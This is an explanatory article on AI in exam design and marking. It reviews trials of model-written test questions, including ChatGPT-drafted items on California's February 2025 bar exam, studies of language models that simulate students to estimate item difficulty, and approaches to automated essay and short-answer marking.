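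With so few questions, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval for the difference in p, from 12 percentage points easier for the model's questions to 16 points harder. To show that two kinds of question are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then test enough questions to rule out a larger one.

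The staff's questions also did little to separate stronger students from weaker ones. The researchers compared the top-scoring 27% of students with the bottom 27%. The share of correct answers was only 9 percentage points higher in the top group on the average staff question, and 8 points higher on the average model question. By the researchers' own criteria, a gap below 20 points is poor, and only two staff questions and one model question reached 20. On nine of the 14 staff questions in the analysis, more than 90% of students answered correctly. The staff's average would have been even lower if the researchers had not excluded a fifteenth question, on which weaker students did clearly better than stronger ones. The exam shows that a model can match questions that barely separate students, but the same model's questions might have measured much less well than those in TIMSS.

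Human editing also varied from trial to trial. A specialist in medical education reviewed every question in the German exam, the Polish researchers deliberately edited almost nothing, and Isley and colleagues left the checking to the model. Each trial therefore tested a whole production process rather than a model alone. The models were also older than those in use at the end of 2026. The newer models should make fewer factual errors, but new trials are needed to show whether they are also better at writing questions of an intended difficulty.

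### What expert reviewers miss

Most studies of model-written questions have relied on expert opinion, which can be misleading. *Looks good on paper* reports two studies of PREPARE, a workflow for generating multiple-choice questions with a language model. In the first, 109 university lecturers put together a mock exam from model-written and human-written questions, and 45% of the questions they chose were model-written. In the second, 336 first-year students answered questions of both kinds, and the model-written ones were psychometrically weaker overall. The paper concludes that such questions may be useful for low-stakes practice but are not yet as good as instructors' own.

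In the Polish trial, expert review seems to have caught some faults in the generated questions and missed others. A third of these questions came from a batch that experts had already rated favourably. In science, only one of the 16 questions from this batch was too difficult, compared with 12 of the other 32, so the experts seem to have been good at spotting questions too hard for a ten-year-old. In mathematics, their approval made no such difference. Three of the four generated questions with negative discrimination came from the approved batch.

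Four questions are too few to prove much, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Discrimination depends on which students choose which wrong answer. A reviewer who knows the intended answer may not notice that a strong student could find a good argument for another option, while a weak student would pick the familiar phrase.

### ChatGPT in the California bar exam

In February 2025, 4,231 people sat California's exam for admission to legal practice, which included 29 questions drafted with ChatGPT. The fullest account is the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (July 2026). The exam's 200 multiple-choice questions count for half of the total score. The State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, had always taken these questions from the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). But NCBE does not allow remote exams, and the State Bar wanted to offer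 one, mainly to save money.

The State Bar hired Kaplan, a test preparation company, to write new questions. A copyright warning from NCBE delayed the contract until August 2024, which left six months to write and check them. NCBE may take up to three years to develop its questions. The contract named the seven subjects of the exam but not the topics within them. It allowed the State Bar to reuse material from its question bank for an exam that some first-year law students take. Staff did not realise until October that this material left out much of criminal procedure, such as the law on searches and confessions, and part of the law of negligence.

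Staff assumed that Kaplan was too busy to fill the gaps and turned to ACS Ventures, the contractor that already did the exam's statistical analysis. According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 filing, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and ran them through ChatGPT. ACS then edited the drafts into a standard structure, but left it to later reviewers to check whether they were accurate, unbiased and suitable for new lawyers. Nobody told the executive director or the governing board, and the State Bar can no longer establish who made the decision.

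After the exam, ACS analysed all 200 questions and found performance issues in 40. These questions were too easy or too hard, distinguished poorly between stronger and weaker candidates, or had options that hardly anyone chose. The breakdown by origin comes from a table in the audit, *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026), and from the State Bar of California's filing.

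| | ChatGPT, through ACS | Kaplan | First-year question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| With negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average p, scored questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

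The difference in the second row is too large to attribute to chance. With 29 questions, the 95% interval around the 45% is roughly 28% to 62%, and even the lower end is well above Kaplan's rate. The three sources look more alike in the last row than they were, because the State Bar had already dropped every question with negative discrimination. With all the removed questions included, average discrimination is about 0.13 for the ChatGPT questions and about 0.18 for each of the other two groups.

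One of the criminal law questions failed. Only 34% of candidates chose the official answer, while 50% chose a single wrong option, and the discrimination was −0.15. The answer key may have been wrong, or a second answer may have been defensible.

### How much was the model's fault?

Several failures affected questions from every source. The State Bar recruited its review panels largely through personal contacts and had no written criteria for who could serve. It then assigned one legal expert to all 200 questions, whereas NCBE has two for each subject, 14 in all. Twenty-three questions were left out of his first review. The State Bar had pretested only 35 of the 200. Twelve days before the exam, the expert reported that six questions might be legally wrong, but the State Bar had already printed and uploaded the paper. Four of the six came from Kaplan and two from the first-year question bank,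 and none came from ChatGPT.

These failures help explain why so many bad questions reached candidates, but they cannot by themselves explain why ChatGPT's questions had problems almost three times as often as Kaplan's. Prejudice against AI does not explain the difference either, because the panels did not know who had written each question.

The editing before and after the panel review differed by source. Kaplan's lawyers wrote and edited their questions over several rounds, and the State Bar sent questions back to them for correction after the review. No lawyer worked on ChatGPT's drafts before the panels saw them.

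Timing probably mattered too. In early autumn, ACS used ChatGPT to write a first batch of 14 questions, two for each subject, for a pretest in November. The best 35 of the 49 pretest questions went into the real exam. Eleven of them were ChatGPT questions, so the other 24 must have come from Kaplan's 35. On this small sample, ChatGPT's questions did at least as well as Kaplan's. ACS drafted the other 18 ChatGPT questions after 30 October, mostly to fill the gaps in criminal law and torts (the branch that includes negligence). Five of the six ChatGPT questions with negative discrimination were in those two subjects.

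The 45% therefore describes ChatGPT drafts that ACS produced in a hurry, mostly on topics everyone else had overlooked. No lawyer had edited them beforehand. The model clearly contributed to that result, because it wrote the drafts. But nobody knows how Kaplan's writers would have done with the same topics in the same few weeks.

Review before the exam was again a poor guide to how the questions would perform. The panels had found fault with 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed from scoring. The legal expert saw 25 of the 29 in his first review and approved all 25 after editing them.

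ACS's double role is a separate problem. The company drafted questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, measured how they had performed and recommended which should count. The California State Auditor criticises the appearance of a conflict of interest but does not report that ACS favoured its own work. ACS removed all six of its questions with negative discrimination, but seven of its 13 flagged questions still counted. The State Bar says it kept flagged questions, whatever their source, when they did not harm the exam's reliability and it needed them to cover the subjects. Poor planning of topics thus created the need for last-minute questions and made weak ones hard to discard.

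### The pass rate

The final pass rate was 65.3%, almost twice the usual figure for a February exam. The rise came from the remedy for large-scale software failures, not from the ChatGPT questions. In a survey after the exam, 53% of respondents reported crashes, 57% reported freezes, and many complained about badly trained invigilators. ACS estimated that 36% would have passed without any remedy, close to the 33.9% who passed in February 2024.

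The remedies account for the rest. The state's supreme court approved a low pass mark and allowed ACS to estimate scores for missing answers, which together added 22 percentage points. For written answers marked twice, the examiners used the higher mark instead of the average, which added 5.4 points. Candidates who scored lower on the performance test than on their essays had their performance test score raised to match, which added 1.9 points; the performance test is a practical legal task. The 23 ChatGPT questions that counted made up only about 7% of the total score.

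### What the auditor recommended

The California State Auditor writes that using AI to develop questions "was not inherently problematic", and none of its six recommendations restricts the practice. The first is that the State Bar should decide which topics it needs, and in what proportions, before anyone starts writing questions. If it had done so in 2024, there would have been no late gaps for ACS to fill. The second is that all questions, whatever their source, should go through a standard review, with enough time to make corrections before the exam.

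Three recommendations concern control. Managers should approve any work outside a contractor's agreement. Contractors should not draft, validate and score the same exam without independent review and formal oversight. Staff should take any substantive change in how the exam is developed to senior leaders and the governing bodies. The last recommendation is to test every new or changed component, such as software tools, early enough to fix it. The deadlines are in December 2026, except for the policy on substantive changes, which is due in January 2027.

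The State Bar agreed to all six recommendations and had already made some changes. It planned to recruit three experts for each subject, and since November 2025 its rules have required the board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft exam questions. Several of the recommendations may never apply, though, because California might stop writing multiple-choice questions if it adopts NCBE's new national exam. When the audit appeared, the supreme court was considering the State Bar's proposal to adopt that exam from July 2028.

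## Can simulated candidates replace trials with real ones?

Field tests need many candidates. Maeda (2024), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, treats 1,000 responses per item as typically enough to estimate difficulty and discrimination, and the school grammar items he worked with had averaged 3,161 each. Testing programmes often get these responses by mixing unscored new items into live exams. This makes the exam longer and lets candidates memorise new items and pass them on. New items also have to wait for the next sitting to be tested.

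Researchers have tried three substitutes for trials with real candidates. One is software that predicts an item's difficulty from its text. Another is asking a language model to judge how hard the item is. The third is having models answer the item, then analysing their answers as if they came from candidates in a field test.

### Estimating difficulty without any answers

Researchers try to predict an item's difficulty from its text by training a statistical model on items of known difficulty. The model learns how difficulty relates to features such as sentence length, or to a numerical summary of the text's meaning. In 2024, 17 teams competed to predict the difficulty of retired items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that the winner's predictions had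 a rank correlation of only 0.25 with real difficulty. A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The winner's typical error was 0.299, against 0.311 for a program that predicted the average for every item. One likely reason is that writers of medical items follow rules against long-winded wording, misleading details and clues to the answer, so well-written items lack many of the features that software could use.

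Asking a language model to rate difficulty is simpler, but the results vary widely. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of items from the USMLE, a Cambridge English reading collection and both sections of the SAT, a US college admission test. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty. They were bunched together and underestimated how hard the items were. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found the same bias in ten models' ratings of 1,031 items from Brazil's national school exam. Even a single model can do well on one exam and badly on another. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with difficulty on SAT mathematics in Li and colleagues' study, but only 0.01 to 0.15 on mathematics items from the US government's NAEP survey in *Take Out Your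 Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Models judge difficulty somewhat better when they choose the harder of two items than when they rate items one at a time. Xiong and colleagues put each item into at least 40 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever item came first. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the difficulty scale that best explains all the choices. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best of six downloadable models, reached a rank correlation of 0.42 on USMLE items, compared with 0.35 from single ratings. Ten to 15 comparisons per item gave nearly the full benefit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 on a held-out set of USMLE items with single ratings alone.

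### From simulated answers to a difficulty estimate

Acquaye and colleagues simulated classrooms of students answering 631 NAEP mathematics questions. They divided each class into NAEP's four achievement levels, with 25%, 35%, 25% and 15% of students from lowest to highest. For every student and question, they gave a model the description of the student's level and told it to answer as such a student would. They marked the answers against the key and fitted a Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, which assumes that all questions discriminate equally well.

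The table illustrates the same procedure with invented answers from ten simulated students to four questions on Weimar Germany. A correct answer is scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Item | Three weak students | Four average students | Three strong students | p | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0.9 | −2.20 |
| B | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 | 0.7 | −0.85 |
| C | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
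| D | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The last column uses an approximation given by Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*:

b ≈ ln((1 − p) / p)

For item B, this is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. A full Rasch fit also estimates each student's ability, which spreads the difficulties slightly further apart but keeps them in the same order.

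If the model answered too accurately when playing the weak students, all ten students might get A, B and C right. Then p would be 1 for all three items, the formula would give no finite difficulty, and the test maker could not tell which item was hardest.

In Acquaye and colleagues' simulations, the combined answers of three Gemma models correlated with the percentage of real students who answered each question correctly at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. The researchers picked these three models because they performed best, which inflates the figures, but the average of all ten models was still 0.72 to 0.74. Increasing the simulated class from 50 to 300 students raised one model's correlations by only 0.04 to 0.07. NAEP publishes these questions and their results, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers reply that a model that had memorised the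 results should have done well when asked for them directly, and none did.

### What an error of 0.18 does

Instead of using role-play, Maeda fine-tuned 61 copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, each to answer like students at one ability level, from three standard deviations below average to three above. The training required 396 grammar items that real students had already answered. On 70 other items, the predicted and true probabilities of a correct answer correlated at 0.82, with a root mean squared error (a typical size of error) of 0.18.

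The 0.82 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools all the ability levels. Strong students do better than weak ones on almost any item, so predictions that captured only this would correlate with the truth. A test maker needs to know how the items differ. The predicted and true proportions of students who answered each item correctly had a correlation of 0.49, with a typical error of 0.15. The true proportions had a standard deviation of 0.16, so predicting the average for every item would have been almost as accurate.

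An error of 0.18 matters most near a pass mark. Suppose a candidate exactly at the pass mark has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, which makes the item good for deciding who passes. With that error, the predicted chance could be 32% or 68%. If the item's discrimination is a = 1.2, it would then seem to suit candidates about 0.6 standard deviations above or below the pass mark, and the test maker might replace it with a worse one.

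Prediction errors can also shift the pass mark. Suppose the test maker adds up the predictions for 40 items to find the score that a borderline candidate should get. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by 0.18 × √40, or 1.1 marks. If every prediction is 0.18 too high, the pass mark is 7.2 marks too high. With a standard deviation of 6 marks and a pass mark near the average, an error of 1.1 marks would change the result for about 7% of candidates, and an error of 7.2 marks would change it for 38%. Maeda's predictions were not too high on average, but models that underestimate difficulty, as in Brant and colleagues' trial, push the pass mark up.

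In LanguageCert's trial, errors on individual items largely cancelled out in the average. Coniam and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a 30-item reading test as 671 imaginary candidates, with the same mix of proficiency levels as 671 real ones. In the most detailed version, they also gave it a syllabus for each level. The simulated candidates answered 55% of items correctly and the real ones 57%. But on one item, 84% of the simulated candidates were correct and only 38% of the real ones, while on another it was 34% and 79%. The simulated candidates also did worse as the test went on, which the real ones did not. The published figures imply a typical error of 19 percentage points per item, which is worse than the 17 points from predicting the real average for every item. This may be partly because GPT-4 filled in a spreadsheet for whole groups of candidates instead of answering separately as each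 one.

### Mistakes that a capable model does not make

Students' mistakes follow from what they do not know. A student who has not learned to borrow from the whole number when subtracting fractions may subtract the smaller fraction from the larger, and so answer 4⅓ − 1⅔ with 3⅓ instead of 2⅔. She will still get 4⅔ − 1⅓ right, because it requires no borrowing. A capable model can solve both problems. If told to act like a weak student, it may still solve both, or it may make mistakes on either one, whether or not the problem requires borrowing. Such mistakes could produce the right average score, but they would not show the test maker that the first problem is much harder.

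Li and colleagues compared language models' answers with students'. Of the third of USMLE items that medical students had found hardest, more than 90% of the models answered 70% correctly. When the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers, the estimated item difficulties had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the difficulties for students. Telling the models to act as weak students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical items actually rose, from 95.2% to 96.0%.

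Telling a model to act as an average student can lower its performance too little or too much. Srivatsa and colleagues placed 11 models on the ability scale of real NAEP students, where the average student is at the 50th percentile. On grade 4 mathematics, OpenAI's o3-mini was at the 99th percentile, and an instruction to act as an average fourth-grader moved it only to the 98th. In reading, the same kind of instruction moved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from the 98th percentile to the 5th. No combination of model and instruction matched the average student in both subjects and all grades.

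A simulation that predicts how many students will fail an item may not predict which wrong answers they will choose. In Acquaye and colleagues' work, the most popular wrong answer among simulated students was also the most popular among real ones for only 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model. Picking one of three wrong options at random would match a third of the time. These simulations are therefore a poor way to find distractors that nobody will choose.

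### Do stronger models make this worse?

Some evidence suggests that models that are better at mathematics are worse at simulating students. Acquaye and colleagues got better simulations from Gemma models than from Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 92% of the questions itself. The Gemma versions that did best solved 72% to 83%. But Llama-3-8B solved 81% and also simulated students poorly, so mathematical skill cannot be the whole explanation. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models' confidence in the right answer with the proportion of people who chose it, and found no clear effect of model size. The correlations were mostly weak, and on some history items for fourth-graders the models were more confident when the item was harder for students. Säuberli and colleagues advise against piloting tests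 with models that have not been specially trained for it.

The most encouraging recent result comes from telling the model what each simulated student can and cannot do. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction problems that 536 real students had answered. They divided the subject into five skills, including borrowing, and gave each simulated student a written profile of the skills mastered. Without profiles, the problem difficulties obtained from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.86 with randomly chosen profiles and 0.90 with profiles in the same proportions as among the real students.

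Their results also help explain why the evidence on stronger models conflicts. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Without profiles, reasoning made the simulation less realistic, raising the average simulated ability from 0.43 to 1.40 standard deviations above that of real students. With random profiles, reasoning raised the rank correlation for difficulty from 0.40 to 0.70. Stronger models seem worse at playing a vaguely described student but better at working out what follows from a precise description. Li and colleagues had deliberately said little about what a weak student was like.

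It is unclear how far this extends beyond fractions. Fifteen items are very few, and researchers have used this dataset since 1990, so it may have been in the models' training data. The best result also relied on real students' answers to the same test, which the maker of a new test would not have. Subtracting fractions divides neatly into skills, but it would be hard to list the skills needed to understand a passage about the Weimar Republic.

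### What rough estimates are good for

A test maker can use rough predictions to decide which items to field-test. In Xiong and colleagues' trial, Gemma 4 identified the harder of two items only about 64% of the time overall, but more than 80% of the time when the items were furthest apart in difficulty. That might be enough to catch extreme items, such as the one-third of GPT-4o's questions in the Polish trial that were far too easy or too hard. The test maker can run a downloadable model on its own computers, which avoids sending unreleased items elsewhere.

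Screening for other faults is riskier. For 11 of Maeda's 70 items, the simulated answers gave a discrimination near or below zero, whatever the real value was. A test maker who trusted those figures would have discarded sound items. Simulation also cannot yet replace real trials for finding items that are unfair to particular groups. Brant and colleagues found that telling models about a student's background changed their difficulty ratings only slightly and inconsistently.

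Predictions could also reduce the number of human responses needed, because IRT software can combine a prediction with a small field test. The reduction depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the Rasch model, N real responses estimate b with a standard error of at best 1/√(0.25N). The smallest typical error in b that Zhou and colleagues obtained was 0.73, which makes the prediction about as informative as seven or eight real responses. An error of 0.3 would make it as informative as 44. A test maker who needs several hundred responses per item would therefore save very few by using current predictions.

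Simulated candidates are more useful for estimating the average difficulty of a whole test, provided that their errors are not all in the same direction. A small human sample can show whether they are. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the method for behavioural research in general. Researchers collect human and model answers to the same questions, estimate the model's error from the differences, and use it to correct the remaining predictions. Adjusting every prediction by the same average amount can remove a general tendency to underestimate difficulty, but it cannot correct errors in how the items are ranked.

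## How does a language model mark an essay or a short answer?

Researchers were using computers to mark essays in the 1960s, and testing companies still use descendants of those programs. These older methods differ from language models in how many marked answers they need and in how much anyone can find out about why an answer got its mark.

### From counting commas to following a rubric

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he called the qualities a teacher cares about "trins" (from "intrinsic") and the things a computer could count in their place "proxes" (from "approximation"). For example, apt word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it.

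Page's team measured 30 features, which Page called proxes, in 272 school essays. At least four teachers had judged each essay, and the team used regression to find the weights that best predicted their judgements. The best single predictor, variation in word length, had a correlation of 0.53 with the teachers' judgements, and all 30 together reached 0.71. Page then applied weights from one set of essays to 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer without labels and invited readers to guess which was the computer. But the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have barely changed its score.

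ETS has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features. They include error rates, vocabulary level, how well developed the essay's parts are, and how closely its words match those of essays at each mark. The score is a weighted sum:

score = c + d × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a feature on a standard scale and each w is that feature's weight. ETS sets c and d so that the program's marks have the same average and spread as a human marker's. The weights can come from regression or from expert opinion. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) compared statistical weights with weights chosen by two committees of writing experts.

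An expert can use such a formula to work out exactly how much each feature added to a mark, but not every feature is a good reason for the mark. For example, the organisation feature measured how far an essay fell short of a five-paragraph model, and a fourth main point earned nothing.

Feature-based programs also need marked essays. For a 1995 test, researchers tuned a later version of Page's program on 1,014 of 1,314 human-marked essays, according to Education Week (1995).

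In the next method, developers fine-tune a language model on marked answers until it predicts the marks, without hand-picked features. More recently, test makers have also begun to give a general model the rubric in a prompt and ask for a mark, which is called zero-shot marking when the prompt has no marked examples. The table adapts Williamson's comparison of the methods on several properties in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual.

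| | Feature-based program | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers needed to build it | Typically a few hundred per topic | A set of marked answers to the task | None, or a few examples |
| What the mark depends on | Features the designers chose | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Can an expert trace how it produced a mark? | Yes | No | No |
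| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Prompting is attractive because a school can mark a new question the same afternoon. However, the school still needs some human marks to check the model's marks, so prompting saves less work than the first row of the table suggests.

### One marking call, step by step

Suppose the history department from the earlier example uses a model to mark its Weimar essays. If candidates wrote by hand, software must first turn the scans into text. Williamson warns that language models used for this may replace an unusual word with a common one or correct a candidate's error, so that the marking model receives text that differs from what the candidate wrote.

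The *prompt* contains the question, the rubric, the essay and instructions on how to reply. It may also describe the candidates and list what to ignore, such as spelling. Longer instructions do not always help. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave five downloadable models either a full rubric or just the scale and the names of any separate qualities to be scored. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised agreement with human marks (QWK) from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave one overall mark. When it scored six qualities of language learners' essays, such as grammar and cohesion, the full rubric lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24. Newer models may handle long rubrics better, but a department would have to test both prompts on essays it had already marked to find out.

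The department also has to choose between one mark for the whole essay and a mark for each criterion. Separate marks for, say, evidence and argument let it control how much each counts and see where a candidate lost marks. But they also require more decisions, each of which can be wrong. Kucia and colleagues found lower agreement on separate criteria than on overall marks, although the essays marked by criterion came from different collections than those given overall marks.

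Marked examples show the model what words like "adequate" mean. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, reviewed 46 studies published up to October 2025 and found that 17 put examples in the prompt. The most useful examples are probably essays near the border between two marks, because the rubric's wording helps least there.

The prompt must also specify the *output format*, so that software can find the mark in the reply. If the department also wants reasons, they can influence the mark only if they come before it, because the model generates its reply in order.

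A model may give the same essay a different mark on a second run, so the department can run it more than once and average the results, as five of the studies in Favero and colleagues' review did. It should also keep a fixed set of essays and have the model mark them again before each exam. Williamson notes that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. An update could make this year's marking harsher than last year's.

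The last step is *rescaling against human marks*. General models often show score compression, the tendency to pull marks towards the middle, and the University of Cambridge reports this from a project on university marking. Suppose teachers mark a sample of essays out of 20, with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. The model gives the same essays an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2. The department can convert each of the model's marks x by

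new mark = 12 + (4/2) × (x − 11)

A 14 becomes 18 and an 8 becomes 6. The formula leaves the essays in the same order, so it cannot move up a good essay that the model ranked too low. It also doubles the model's random errors along with the spread. If the model is too harsh by a steady amount, adding a constant is enough. Kucia and colleagues found that their models were so consistently harsh on grammar that very small samples of human marks could reveal it.

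### A three-mark question about a puddle

A short answer usually has a rubric that lists creditworthy points. Here is an invented question for a school science test: *Explain why a puddle dries faster on a windy day.* The rubric gives one mark for each of these points:

1. Water evaporates from the puddle.
2. The wind carries away the damp air above it.
3. Because the air above stays drier, the water keeps evaporating quickly.

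One pupil writes: *The water turns into gas and the wind blows it away so theres room for more.*

The pupil never uses the word "evaporates", but "turns into gas" means the same here, so the answer earns the first mark. The second mark depends on what "it" refers to. If "it" means liquid water blown out of the puddle, the explanation is a different one, but "it" most naturally means the gas, and most markers would give the mark. The third mark is harder to decide because "room for more" could be an everyday way of saying that drier air allows faster evaporation, or it could come from the mistaken idea that air has a fixed number of spaces for water.

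The rubric does not make clear whether the answer is worth 2 or 3. An examiner might accept "room for more" from an 11-year-old and reject it from a 16-year-old, because the question is meant to measure something different at each age. A model will return a mark anyway, and could write a convincing reason for either one. The examiner should therefore decide, add the decision to the rubric and have every answer marked again. Even the simplest automatic marking needs such decisions. In Williamson's example, the correct answer is "oxygen", and someone still has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol.

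Correctness matters more than style in short answers. On a three-mark question about why a puddle dries faster in wind, *Damp air gets took away and dry air comes so it evaporates quicker* earns full marks. *Increased airflow raises the temperature of the water, thereby accelerating evaporation* is more polished but earns one mark at most, because wind normally cools a puddle. An essay rubric may reward good prose, but on this question any credit for polish adds construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something the question isn't meant to test.

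A correct answer that nobody expected is the hardest to mark. Another pupil writes: *Wind pushes the water outwards, so the puddle gets wider and more of it can evaporate at once.* This is true, since a larger surface loses water faster, but it earns only the first mark under the rubric. A human marker who noticed the problem would ask the senior examiner, who could extend the rubric for everyone. A department can instruct a model to flag such answers instead of marking them, but this works only if the model identifies the physics as sound. A fine-tuned model's training data may not have included the answer. In England, the problem is likely to arise during live marking, because exam boards there almost never test questions beforehand.

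### Comparing essays in pairs

Comparative judgement avoids rubric marks altogether. Judges look at two essays and say which is better, and software builds a scale from many such decisions. The American psychometrician Louis Thurstone developed the theory in the 1920s, according to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*; the company runs comparative judgement for schools. A common modern version uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each essay has a quality q and the probability that a judge prefers essay A to essay B is

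P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B)))

This is the item response formula with a = 1 and a second essay's quality in place of the question's difficulty. Suppose judges compare essays A and B 15 times, and A wins 10. They also compare B and C 15 times, and B wins 10. The formula depends only on differences in quality, so B can be set at 0. A beats B twice as often as it loses, which puts A ln 2, or 0.69, above B. By the same reasoning, C is 0.69 below B. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If judges compared them and C usually won, a single scale would not fit their preferences.

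With more essays, the software searches for the values of q that make all the observed decisions most probable. Judges don't need to see every pair, which matters because 500 essays make 124,750 pairs. The result shows only how the essays rank and how far apart they are. The best essay in a weak class still comes top, so someone has to link the scale to outside standards before using it to assign grades.

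Human judging also takes a lot of time. In *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, the English exam board AQA doubted that the method was practical for its GCSE English Language exam, which pupils usually take at 16. In 2019 the exam produced more than a million scripts for about 4,500 examiners. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* reports that the board has found the method useful on a smaller scale, for checking that grade boundaries in two exam series represented similar standards. Language models could largely remove the objection about time if their decisions are good enough.

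### No More Marking's AI judges

The largest body of evidence on this comes from No More Marking, a company that sells the service. It first had language models mark against a rubric and found that they made large, baffling errors, so it had them compare pieces of writing instead. Schools Week reported that in an early trial the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while human judges in a recent assessment had agreed with each other 87% of the time.

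No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* gives results from about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14 in 177 schools. The AI agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions. Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company attributes all the very large disagreements to human error, often caused by poor handwriting, but its own staff made that assessment.

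An agreement rate of 83% is hard to interpret on its own. Guessing would produce 50%, and the rate also depends on which pairs the judges see. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two judges who share exactly the same scale agree 50% of the time on essays of equal quality and 79% on essays 2 units apart. The human rate in similar projects, about 85%, is therefore a better comparison than 100%. In the company's first national history assessment, which tested knowledge as well as writing, agreement was 77%.

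No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* compares schools that chose AI judges with schools that did not, in an assessment of 7- and 8-year-olds. Both groups averaged 493 points, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The AI may have compressed the scores, or it may have added less random error than human judges. Assuming the pupils in both groups were equally varied, random error alone could explain the difference only if it made up at least 28% of the variance in the human-judged scores.

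The company also reports that scores from AI rubric marking correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on another writing assessment, compared with 0.7 or more for human comparative judgement. AI comparative judgement did about as well as human judgement on this measure. The rubric trials came earlier, so newer models may account for some of the difference between the two AI methods.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, acknowledge that consistent judging could in principle reflect something as trivial as essay length. They argue that it doesn't, partly because AI scores rise as children get older and correlate from one session to the next. But older children also tend to write more, and some children always write more than others, so scores based on length would show both patterns to some extent.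 The company plans to compare AI scores with reading test scores, which would provide more independent evidence. Christodoulou and Wheadon also say that the AI still struggles with unusual responses.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, so that teachers still see every piece of writing twice. Test makers that use rubrics combine AI and human marking in other ways.

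A machine can serve as a *second marker*. Attali and Burstein describe how the GMAT, a business school admission test, gave each essay one mark from a person and one from e-rater, which replaced a second person. A large gap between the two marks could indicate a mistake by either marker. For this purpose, ETS preferred e-rater's marks to be as spread out as a human's, even though less spread-out marks would usually have agreed better with the human ones.

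A model can instead be used to check human marking, without its own mark ever counting towards the result. In England's main school exams, a second person sees a script only if the exam board selects it for a quality check or reviews it after the results. A model could mark every script as well and send those with the biggest differences from the human mark to a senior examiner. Williamson considers this kind of use promising. Ofqual's current rules do not allow AI to be the only marker.

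A third possibility is to let the model mark most answers and *send the uncertain ones to people*. Suppose a model gives the wrong mark to 100 of 1,000 answers, and people re-mark 200 of the 1,000 correctly. If the 200 are chosen at random, they will include about 20 of the errors, and about 80 will remain. If the 200 are the answers the model is least certain about, and they include 60 of the errors, 40 will remain.

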